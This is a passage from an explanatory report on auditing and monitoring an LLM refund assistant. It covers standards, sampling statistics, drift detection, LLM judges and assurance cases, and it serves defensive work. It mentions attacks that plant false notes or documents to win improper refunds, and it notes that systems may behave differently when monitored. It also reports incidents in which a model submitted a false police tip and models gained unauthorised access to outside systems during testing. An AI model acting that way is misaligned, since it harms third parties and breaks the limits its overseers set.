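ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes that govern its use of AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits. ETSI's European standard is narrower and covers the security of AI models and systems. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the UK government's voluntary AI cyber security code. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines give auditors procedures for checking individual controls.

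| Source | Documents and records | Demonstrated performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI policy, objectives, risk assessments and audit findings | Audits of whether the management system works in practice |
| ETSI's standard, based on the UK code | An inventory of assets, and an audit trail for models, data and prompts | Tests before deployment, a tested incident plan, and verified human oversight where it serves to reduce a risk |
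| Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines | Approved policies, access lists, change approvals and exceptions | Simulated faults, incident exercises and independent penetration tests |

Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 check practice as well as documents. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors* explains that internal auditors have to check that the management system is effectively implemented, and the second stage of a certification audit examines how that management system operates. Both audits assess the organisation's management. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, so the retailer could hold one while 5% of attacks on its assistant succeeded.

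ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters most after release. Companies "shall" log the actions of the system and its users, but they "should" analyse those logs and monitor the system's performance for changes that could affect security. A company can therefore meet the monitoring requirement by storing logs without analysing them. The standard is stricter about incident plans and human oversight, where a document alone is not enough.

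Sotiropoulos does not cover how to verify that a company follows the UK code, and ETSI covers how to assess compliance with its own standard in a separate document, TS 104 216. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are more practical. To check whether a company notices unplanned changes in its application, auditors simulate faults, such as a drop in answer quality, and trace whether the alerts reach the right people. For human supervision, however, auditors only check whether the company measures how effective the supervision is. The planted reports would give the retailer such a measurement.

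The retailer could sensibly use ETSI's requirements as its minimum, make the recommendations on log analysis and independent testers mandatory too, and use the Cloud Security Alliance's procedures to check compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would add less support to the claim about refunds, though business partners may want one. Companies that already manage information security under a similar standard can build on that work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK adapted its existing security processes when it introduced ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI assistant.

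### What programs can check, and what people must

A program can check any rule that it can compare with complete records. It can confirm that every change has an approval, that no refund exceeded the limit in force and that each monthly scan took place. It can also check every record, whereas a person usually takes a sample. Suppose 3 of last quarter's 60 changes to the assistant had no approval. An auditor who examines 25 at random has a 19% chance of missing all three:

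(35 × 34 × 33) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.19

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a format that links each control to the risk it addresses, and then to the organisation's objective and policy. If the retailer's program found an unauthorised refund of $230, staff could follow these links from the refund limit that failed to the risk of improper refunds and the related policy, which would help them judge how urgent the failure is.

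Records rarely show why people acted as they did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. A program could flag every damage report that an employee confirmed within three seconds, but the auditor would still have to interview or observe the employee to learn whether they had already studied the photograph on another screen.

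In interviews, people often describe the procedure they are supposed to follow rather than what they actually do. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a real case from the previous week and asking the employee to work through it again on screen.

### The paperwork objection

Critics object that audits reward paperwork, and they are right where auditors look only at documents. Writing a policy is easier than following it, and companies soon learn which documents auditors want to see. A large, careless company with a compliance department could then do better in an audit than a small, careful one that writes little down. Even a well-run audit of management does not measure an application's security. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for AI that controls physical systems, therefore keeps its finding on a company's conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 separate from its diagnosis of the system.

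The usual argument for checking processes is that technical tests cannot show who will act on a warning. Suppose a working attack spreads on a Friday evening and produces 20 improper $200 refunds an hour. With the same model, filters and attack success rate, the retailer loses at most $4,000 if an employee responds to the alert within an hour, but $240,000 if nobody sees it until Monday morning, 60 hours later.

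This is a good reason to check processes, but not to rely on documents. A rota naming the person on duty is weak evidence that somebody will respond. An unannounced exercise on a Saturday night is much stronger evidence, although it tests only the people working that night, so the retailer would need to repeat it with others. If the retailer has five days a quarter for process checks, it should probably spend four on exercises, planted cases and complete comparisons of records. It should spend the fifth on the documents, because without a written rule nobody could say whether the $500 weekend broke it.

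## Monitoring the application in use

Checks on processes show whether employees would act on a warning. Monitoring has to supply that warning by measuring what the application does with real customers after release. The refund assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, far more than employees can read, so the retailer has to decide which ones to examine and how large a change should cause concern. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of an LLM application's outputs in use, beyond basic error rates and response times.

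### Six things to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. NIST published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The categories, questions and difficulties in the table come from the report, and the measures apply them to the refund assistant.

| Category | Question | Possible measure | Difficulties reported |
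|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of conversations that break the refund policy | Few reliable reference answers; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed order lookups | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Share of customers who then ask for an employee | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
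| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Refund requests that the payment tool rejected | Systems that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Customer data kept past its deletion date | Complex, changing rules; few checks for breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers get more wrongful refusals | Few measures of benefit; incident logs miss widely spread harm |

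The researchers drafted categories from 23 papers. Separately, they gave the papers' abstracts to three language models and asked each for about six categories. They used their own categories and the models' to make a first draft. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, attended by 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Participants in the largest workshop proposed their own categories before seeing the draft. The literature review grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into the categories, which the team revised along the way.

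The choice of six categories is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and the report acknowledges that they overlap. The method also records what people discussed, which may differ from what causes the most harm. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshops than of the papers, and security a smaller one.

In every category, practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, companies share little information about incidents, and qualified staff are hard to hire. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report documents these problems without solving them, so the retailer can use it to check for neglected areas but not as a manual.

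There is also little evidence on how well the available tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 described offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside the academic literature and included many vendors' claims. A retailer that buys a monitoring tool should therefore test it by planting known violations and counting how many it finds.

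### From a log to a new test

Monitoring the refund assistant takes seven steps:

1. Log each conversation, including the retrieved documents and notes, every tool request and its result, and the versions of the model and instructions.
2. Sample some of the logged conversations.
3. Grade the sample, usually with an LLM judge that has the refund policy in front of it.
4. Compare the number of violations with a baseline, the number that is normal when the assistant works acceptably.
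5. Alert a named employee if the difference is too large to put down to chance.
6. Investigate the cause.
7. Feed new failures into the security tests and the set of legitimate claims.

The log has to cover the steps inside the application, because the final reply may not show what went wrong. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with Anthropic's Research feature, in which several agents search for information in parallel. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or run into failing tools, and found the causes only after they began recording each step in live use.

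If the retailer compares each week with the previous one, a slow decline may never be large enough in any single week to trigger an alarm. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated as products and customers change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or face adaptive inputs. The retailer could keep the baseline from its last full security test and replace it only after another one, so that the assistant's own decline does not become part of the baseline.

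Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the observing, detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. None of their sources covered monitoring of a whole system, from incoming data to business results. This gap makes it harder to trace a fault from one part to another. Investigators of the refund assistant can first check whether the flagged conversations are real violations, then compare violation rates between model versions, products and policy documents. If nearly all the new violations concern headphones and began on the day an employee edited the headphone policy, the edit probably caused them.

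The retailer should then turn a confirmed failure into a test case, removing customers' details and recording the correct outcome. It should also add several variants, since a repair may fix only the original wording. New cases can also improve the detector. In *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system for detecting changes in agents' behaviour, users label each alert as true or false, and the detector adjusts its reference examples. Before the new examples take effect, the system fully evaluates both the old and new sets, in case the correction makes detection worse elsewhere.

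### Five ways to find problems

A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection. It is the retailer's only method for estimating the rate of violations among all its customers without further assumptions, but it finds few rare events.

Targeted triggers select conversations with suspicious features, such as a second refund to the same account within a week, a rejected request to the payment tool or a customer's sixth attempt at the same claim. They find more attacks per conversation examined. But because the selected conversations are unusual, their violation rate is a poor guide to the rate in other conversations. Attackers who discover a trigger can also stay just below its threshold.

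Scheduled test prompts are fixed requests that a program sends every night from a test account. A change in the results beyond ordinary random variation is a sign that the assistant has changed, so these prompts are well suited to catching unannounced model updates. They cannot reveal new kinds of customer requests, and a test account may lack the memory that affects real conversations.

User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but participants in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Complaints about the refund assistant are also skewed, because honest customers who are wrongly refused a refund have a reason to complain, while people who obtain improper refunds do not. Complaints can therefore help the retailer find excessive refusals, but a fall in complaints might mean that the assistant has started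 approving every claim.

Drift statistics compare the distribution of inputs or outputs now with the distribution in an earlier period. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course, names three common ones:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of refund requests used to be for less than $50 and only 45% are now, the statistic is at least 0.15.
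- The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every request rose by $5, the distance would be $5.
- Maximum mean discrepancy can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so it can respond to new topics as well as new amounts.

These statistics are inexpensive because they need no grading, but a change in the distribution may be harmless. With 10,000 requests on each of two days, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about two percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level. Christmas shopping could easily produce a gap of that size. Conversely, ten attacks among 10,000 conversations would barely move any of the three statistics. Naveed and colleagues stress that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences. The retailer should treat drift as a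 reason to grade more conversations, not as evidence of a fault.

### What 200 graded conversations a day can show

Suppose the retailer grades a random 200 conversations a day, or 2% of the total, and that the assistant breaks the refund policy in 1% of all conversations. Most of these violations are ordinary mistakes, such as quoting the wrong returns period, and have nothing to do with attacks. The LLM judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags nine in ten violations, and a specificity of 98%, so it wrongly flags one in fifty compliant conversations. The share it flags is

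0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

or about 2.9%. Only 0.009 of this comes from real violations, so 0.009 / 0.0288, or about 31%, of the flags are correct. On an average day the judge raises 5.8 flags, of which 1.8 are correct and four are false. The judge is fairly accurate, yet most of its flags are wrong because compliant conversations outnumber violations by 99 to one. The correction for grading errors used for security tests would recover the 1% rate from the 2.9%.

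Now suppose violations rise to 3%, which means 300 a day instead of 100. The judge flags 4.6% of conversations, or 9.3 a day on average. A common rule raises an alarm when the daily count is more than three standard deviations above its normal average. The standard deviation here is

√(200 × 0.0288 × 0.9712) ≈ 2.4

so the limit is 5.8 + 3 × 2.4, or just under 13, and the alarm sounds at 13 flags. At the higher violation rate, the count reaches 13 on only 14% of days. The retailer would wait an average of 1/0.14, or about seven days, and would have a 12% chance of hearing nothing for two weeks. The rule is slow because it ignores the previous days. Ten flags on one day are unremarkable, but ten flags a day for a week are strong evidence of a change.

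A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* places such monitoring in the tradition of change-point detection, which goes back to E. S. Page's work in 1954 and tries to notice a change quickly while limiting false alarms. The retailer first chooses an allowance between the normal average of 5.8 flags and the worrying average of 9.3, for example 8. Each day it adds the number of flags to a running total, subtracts 8, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

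S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 8)

Here x_t is the number of flags on day t, and S_t is the total after that day. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 6. In this invented run, the violation rate rises on day 3:

| Day | Flags | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 (alarm) |

No day comes near 13 flags, so the daily rule would have stayed silent throughout.

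The retailer can do better still if an employee reads each day's flags, about six on a normal day, and counts only the confirmed violations. These average 1.8 a day normally and 5.4 after the change, and false flags no longer obscure the difference. The next table compares the three rules.

| Rule | Average time to notice a rise to 3% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more flags in a day | 7.1 days | 177 days |
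| Cumulative sum of flags, allowance 8, alarm at 6 | 4.7 days | 189 days |
| 7 or more confirmed violations in a day | 3.4 days | 412 days |

Each day of delay adds about 200 violations, so the cumulative sum prevents nearly 500 more than the daily rule does. The figures assume that violations occur independently, and the last row also assumes that the employee reads every flag on the same day and makes no mistakes. The retailer could also apply a cumulative sum to the confirmed violations, which would help most with smaller or more gradual increases.

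*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise combines human and automated grading. A grading model scores every case, people score a few of the same cases, and the method uses the differences between their scores to correct the model's average. In experiments with a question-answering model that began to receive harder questions, this shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate grading models gave tighter estimates, so the method reduces the need for human grades most when the grading model is good.

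### Whether the assistant or the grader changed

Flags may also increase because the judge has become worse, which could happen when a supplier updates its model. If the judge's specificity falls from 98% to 96% while violations stay at 1%, it flags 4.9% of conversations, slightly more than if violations had tripled.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed "anchor set" of conversations, which the current judge then regrades at regular intervals. Because the conversations and human labels never change, a change in how often the judge agrees with the labels suggests that the judge has changed. If the retailer's anchor set contained 500 compliant conversations, it would expect the judge to wrongly flag about 10 of them at a specificity of 98%, and about 20 at 96%.

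An anchor set becomes outdated, though. If customers start asking about a new product, the judge may grade those conversations badly while still grading the old ones well. The employee who reads the daily flags would notice more false ones, but not violations the judge no longer recognises. To find those, someone also has to read a few unflagged conversations.

*Who Drifted* also criticises the common habit of rerunning a significance test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 30 independent tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one. The paper proposes using an e-process instead, which works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. A team starts with $1 and may check its winnings as often as it likes. If nothing has changed, the chance that the winnings will ever reach $20 is at most 5%. An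 e-process protects better against false alarms than the cumulative sum, which will eventually raise one, but it may take longer to detect a change.

### Why monitoring cannot replace attack testing

The random sample works for ordinary mistakes because they happen about 100 times a day. Successful attacks are much rarer. Each has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so if five succeed in a year, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.98⁵, or 90%. The judge's imperfect sensitivity raises the chance that none is flagged to 91%. Even if the judge did flag an attack, it would be one of about 2,100 flags that year, most of them false.

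The result is not much better if attacks succeed 1% of the time, the retailer's claimed limit. At ten attacks a day, 36 or 37 would succeed in a year, and there would still be about an even chance that the judge flagged none of them. This estimate assumes that the judge recognises attacks as well as it recognises ordinary mistakes, but a story that led the assistant to pay may also lead the judge to accept the payment as correct.

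Grading every conversation would flag four or five of the five successful attacks, but it would produce about 105,000 flags a year in total. Targeted triggers would make better use of the effort. Suppose a set of triggers selects 200 conversations a day and catches four in five successful attacks. Grading these conversations would flag an average of 3.6 of the five attacks, 40 times as many as grading a random sample of the same size.

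Even perfect monitoring can detect only attacks that someone has tried. If nobody has tried to plant a false note in the assistant's memory, the logs can't show whether that attack would work. The retailer's testers made 150 attempts through the notes before release, more than real attackers might make in years. Logs that show no attacks are therefore weak evidence of security, and they can't replace repeating the tests after a change or on a schedule.

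### Readiness contracts

Some failures are much easier to detect than a change in a violation rate. An expired password or an unreachable document can stop an agent from working properly, though it may continue to produce plausible answers. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) addresses these failures in agents that employees without engineering training build for themselves. One such agent had begun to handle sensitive work in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how people would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

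Their proposal, published in July 2026, starts with a dependency map, which lists everything the agent needs in order to work, including its model, instructions, tools, documents, permissions and schedules, as well as whoever or whatever uses its output. A readiness contract then sets out the minimum observable conditions for using the agent. Levy and Berger give five conditions for an agent that extracts information from technical documents. They translate easily to the refund assistant:

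| Condition in the example contract | Check for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach its source documents and search index | It can open every current policy document |
| Typical queries return current, relevant material | A question about a cracked kettle retrieves the current policy on damaged goods |
| Tools run and return the expected fields | A test order lookup returns the price and delivery date |
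| The output has the required structure | A refund request contains an order number, an amount and a reason |
| The agent has a valid owner and an escalation path | A named employee is responsible, and the alert reaches a deputy when that person is away |

A program checks the contract on a schedule and after relevant changes. It records which condition failed, how serious the failure is, how strong the evidence is and what would repair it. A failure means that people should not treat the agent as fully ready, though some of its answers may still be correct. For an important agent, a failure may lead to restrictions until someone fixes the problem.

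Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios, reaching the expected conclusion in all of them. In two, the auditor correctly declined to confirm readiness because it had been given insufficient evidence. Six cases written by the auditor's own developers show only that the idea is workable. The trial did not measure how many real failures the auditor would miss or how often it would raise false alarms. The auditor also depends on an LLM that can drift like the agents the auditor examines.

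For the refund assistant, ordinary program code can check most of the contract, which removes that last problem. The checks use few enough resources to run every hour, and they suit sudden, complete failures. They would not have caught the nine improper refunds in the three-month retest, because the documents, tools and owner were all in order.

### How long a logged action can go unnoticed

Logs of an application's actions help only when someone examines them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case where a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The model had sent a false tip through a police department's page for unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything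 Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

The evidence had therefore been in the logs for 72 days before anyone noticed it, and the police heard about it nine days later. If an attack on the refund assistant took $200 a day and went unnoticed for as long, the retailer would lose $14,400, nearly twice the annual loss it had accepted. The time between an event and its discovery is a better guide to how well monitoring works than the amount of data logged, so the retailer should set a target for that time and measure it by planting test events in the log.

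### Privacy, costs and reviewers' workload

The refund assistant's logs contain names, addresses and complaints, and some customers will mention an illness or a family problem to explain a late return. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor a system without invading its users' privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of activity can still identify people, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. Some monitoring tools report only aggregated patterns, which protects individuals better but gives investigators less detail. Others keep the full data inside the organisation and rely on its safeguards.

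A short retention period protects customers but can destroy evidence of an attack before anyone discovers it. If the retailer deleted everything after 30 days, an investigator could not reconstruct an event discovered on day 72. A reasonable compromise is to delete most conversation text after 30 days and keep the tool requests, amounts and version numbers for a year, with order numbers replaced by codes. Employees could keep the text of a flagged conversation until they closed the case. If the retailer could reverse the codes, the retained records would still be personal data, so it would have to restrict access to the records.

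Workshop participants also described the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a serious obstacle, especially for agents that work on long tasks. For the refund assistant, storage is probably the smallest part of that cost. If each conversation is 50 kilobytes, a year of complete logs takes up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Grading costs more. At an assumed two cents per conversation, grading 200 a day would cost about $1,500 a year. Grading all 10,000 daily conversations would cost $73,000 a year, ten times the maximum annual loss from attacks at a 1% success rate.

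Reviewers' attention is even more limited. At five minutes per flag, an employee needs half an hour to review the six flags from the daily sample. Grading every conversation would produce 288 flags a day, which would take 24 hours to review, a full day's work for three people. Around 200 of those flags would be false, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully, as people approving an agent's commands do. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale.

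One remedy is to have a second judge grade whatever the first one flags. If it has the same accuracy and its errors are independent, the daily flags fall from 288 to 85, and about 95% of them are correct. But the two judges together catch 81% of violations instead of 90%. Two judges built on the same model would probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. *Nautilus Compass* has people label borderline alerts first and estimates that this could reduce labelling tenfold, but the estimate is theoretical and has not been tested with users.

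Another approach is to begin with a scan of everything that takes little compute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew of and no others as serious.

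An earlier search missed the fourth incident because of which transcripts it covered. It included only about 141,000, those in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access, but a model could also have had access in some of the others. For a few dollars a day, a program could scan all 10,000 of the refund assistant's conversations and every payment, then send the 200 most suspicious conversations to the judge. The retailer should also keep the random sample, because it is the only regular check on what the scan overlooks.

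## Combining the evidence into a current verdict

Three months after release, the retailer has three recent results for its refund assistant. Nine of 600 attacks obtained an improper refund, all the quarter's process checks passed, and 97% of conversations in the monitoring sample complied with the refund policy. Before giving a verdict, the retailer has to decide how each result affects its claim that fewer than 1% of attack attempts succeed, and how long each result remains valid.

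### An assurance case for the refund assistant

An assurance case links a claim to its evidence, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a hierarchy in which broader claims rest on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on concrete evidence. Engineers often draw the hierarchy as a diagram, but a table is enough for the refund assistant.

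The top claim is that, in the current configuration, fewer than 1% of attack attempts obtain an improper refund when customers have ten tries each and may use any of the four routes. Three narrower claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed less than 1% of the time | 600 attempts on a copy of the live assistant | Nine of the attempts succeeded |
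| Staff keep the safeguards working | Change approvals, planted false reports and a timed incident exercise | The planted reports may have been easier to spot than real fraud |
| The assistant follows the refund policy with real customers | 97% compliance in the monitoring sample | The LLM judge may accept a well-told false story |

Assurance specialists call such doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater, such as the nine refunds, is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence for a claim that may still be true. For example, if the planted reports were too easy, the exercise would not show that staff are good at catching fraud, even if they are.

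In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) require case builders to refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. They also count minor doubts, because ten may be tolerable when a hundred are not. The retailer cannot treat the nine refunds as a residual doubt, because they directly contradict the main claim.

People who build a case for their own product want it to succeed and may overlook its weaknesses. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, therefore recommend that outsiders also search for defeaters. A case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages, so programs can help with the reading. But when Yu and colleagues had four LLMs review assurance cases, the models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to be useful, so human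 reviewers were still necessary.

### When evidence expires

Traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, according to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026). The refund assistant's memory grows all day, so its assurance case needs to record when each result is no longer valid evidence.

*R-BED* (2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this purpose. Each entry names the claim, the test behind it, an owner, a review date and, if necessary, an expiry date. It also lists the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, documents and memory that the result applies to. When one of these changes, the effect on the evidence depends on how strongly the result relied on that component and how large the change was. Some changes have no effect, while others require human review of the evidence or a repeat of the test.

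Part of the retailer's register might look like this:

| Evidence | Maximum age | If the model changes | If an employee corrects the returns policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack test | 90 days | Repeat all 600 attempts | Repeat the 150 document attempts |
| Direct tests of the payment tool's limits | 1 year | No effect | No effect |
| Process checks | 90 days | Review whether staff followed the update procedure | Review whether someone approved the edit |
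| Monitoring sample | 7 days | Start a new sample | Review whether the judge has the new text |

*Provable Compliance* (2026) expresses the age limit as a simple rule:

current time − time of observation ≤ maximum age

The maximum age of evidence depends on its source, its type and the risk, and certain events can shorten it. If a source is unavailable, the system has to apply a rule chosen in advance, such as holding the transaction, instead of assuming that the last result is still true.

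Evidence cannot be judged by its age alone. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the loss of support over time "evidence decay" and points out that recent data can also be invalid. For example, if the retailer ran a test yesterday with the assistant's memory switched off, the result is recent, but it does not apply to the assistant that customers use.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) illustrates the danger of judging evidence only by its content. In an experiment with AI agents that manage computer networks, researchers presented 27 records that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, replaced the real record or predated a fault. A content-only check accepted all 27, while fixed rules on origin and freshness rejected them all and accepted the nine valid records. The researchers built these cases from only three original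 runs, so the result shows that the rules can work but not how often they would fail in practice.

Matching an attack test to the current system is harder when the assistant's memory keeps changing. The retailer could set a tolerance, such as accepting the test until the assistant has stored 50,000 new notes. This is more practical than having the register identify the memory by its exact contents, which would invalidate the test at the first new note, or leave memory out, which would keep the test valid however much the assistant learned. The limit of 50,000 would be a guess at first, but the retailer could adjust it after a few retests.

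When an application changes, the claims affected should no longer count toward the verdict until there is new evidence for them. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such a procedure for autonomous systems. Engineers reopen the affected claims, rank them by safety importance and by how much effort it would take to replace the evidence, and assign a new version number once they have replaced it.

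### How the TAIP engine reaches a verdict

The Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP) engine automates much of this work. "Posture" is a cybersecurity term for the current state of an organisation's defences. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (September 2026) applies the engine to an AI tool that looks for faults in program code. The engine's verdict is whether a company can currently rely on that tool when deciding whether to accept a change to its software.

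The engine needs a tree of claims, a policy and a description of the active configuration. The top of the tree is the main claim, and the leaves are individual tests. The calculation then runs from the leaves upwards:

1. **Admit evidence.** For each leaf, the engine accepts only observations with the right scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity. It keeps the others on file but does not use them.
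2. **Score each leaf.** Each accepted observation has a value x between 0 and 1. With m observations, the leaf's score is their average, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m)/m.
3. **Combine the scores.** The score of a higher claim is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_ks_k, where s₁ to s_k are the scores of the claims or tests directly below it. The policy sets the weights w₁ to w_k, which add up to 1.
4. **Apply the rules.** The engine compares each score with its threshold and checks the branches that the policy makes mandatory.
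5. **Return a verdict.** At the top of the tree, the engine publishes the result and attaches any exceptions from lower down.

There are four possible verdicts:

- **Inconclusive:** required evidence is missing, or the engine could not admit it.
- **Fail:** a mandatory branch failed, or a score missed a threshold that the policy requires.
- **Pass with exceptions:** the overall score passed, but a non-mandatory branch did not.
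- **Pass:** none of the above applies.

If the engine checks for missing evidence before breaches, it could report a clear breach of the attack limit as "inconclusive" because a monitoring sample has expired. No monitoring result could undo that breach, so the retailer should have the engine report both the breach and the expired sample.

### Why policy, evidence and computation are separate

In the TAIP design, the policy sets out what the organisation will accept, the evidence records what happened, and the program calculates the verdict. These parts are separate, so each can change without the others.

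Suppose the retailer tightens its limit from 1% to 0.5%. It can apply the new policy to the existing 600 attempts without attacking the assistant again. If the supplier changes the model, the engine stops counting the old attempts and returns "inconclusive" until testers have repeated them. Neither change requires a programmer to rewrite the calculation, which is useful for a company with hundreds of applications and rules that vary by country.

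The separation also makes manipulation easier to notice. A test team that decided both what had happened and what was acceptable could record a doubtful refund as proper to stay below the limit. With separate records, the team has to report the refund, and someone else has to decide openly whether to tolerate it. People can still falsify the evidence, and a badly written translation program could misread it. TAIP also cannot correct a wrong label in a test set or an unsupported finding from the tool that supplied the evidence.

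### What the TAIP experiment measured

The researchers ran an existing code auditor, RepoAudit, 80 times on a small benchmark for one common programming error, using GPT-4o mini for 40 runs and GPT-4.1 for the other 40. They kept the results and measured how quickly TAIP could produce a new verdict after a change. Before the experiment, they set a limit of five seconds, the longest delay they considered reasonable in a software release process.

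Each of three policy changes took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one context, meaning one claim tree with its own configuration and evidence. The researchers then updated 1,000 contexts at once, 30 times. The slowest update took 1.62 seconds with one worker process and 0.32 seconds with eight. All 1,000 contexts were copies of a single set of evidence, on one computer, and the timing excluded running RepoAudit and calling its model.

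A timing counted only if TAIP had responded to the change as expected. A stricter policy had to turn "pass with exceptions" into "fail", and a new model had to produce "inconclusive". These checks show that TAIP followed its rules in the tested cases. But the experiment measured speed and did not test whether RepoAudit was trustworthy when TAIP passed it or untrustworthy when TAIP failed it.

The speed of the final calculation matters when an automated release process depends on the result. It matters much less to the retailer, which needs days to run 600 attacks and investigate the results, so a calculation that took a minute would add little to the total time.

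### A good average and a failed limit

Suppose the retailer gives the attack retest a weight of 0.4, and process checks and monitoring 0.3 each. The retest scores 0.985 because 591 of the 600 attacks failed. Process checks score 1.0 and monitoring scores 0.97, so the overall score is

0.4 × 0.985 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.985

This is well above an overall threshold of, say, 0.95. However, the policy makes the 1% attack limit mandatory, so the attack score has to exceed 0.99. It is only 0.985, so the verdict is "fail".

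The next table shows how other results would change the verdict. It assumes that monitoring has a non-mandatory threshold of 0.98.

| Situation | Attack test | Processes | Monitoring | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-month results | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.985 | Fail |
| No attack succeeds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.991 | Pass with exceptions |
| No attack succeeds, and monitoring improves | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.997 | Pass |
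| The model changed yesterday | No valid evidence | 1.0 | No valid evidence | None | Inconclusive |

Without the mandatory limit, the average would hide much worse results. If the other two scores stayed the same, 61 of the 600 attacks (more than 10%) could succeed before the average fell below 0.95.

The attack score also ignores the size of the test. Twenty attempts without a success score 1.0, as do 600, although the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate is about 14% after 20 attempts and 0.5% after 600. The retailer should therefore apply the mandatory limit to the upper bound instead of the measured rate. The three-month retest fails either way, and its upper bound is about 2.6%. This means the evidence does not support the claim, although the retest did not prove it false.

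### The Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstration

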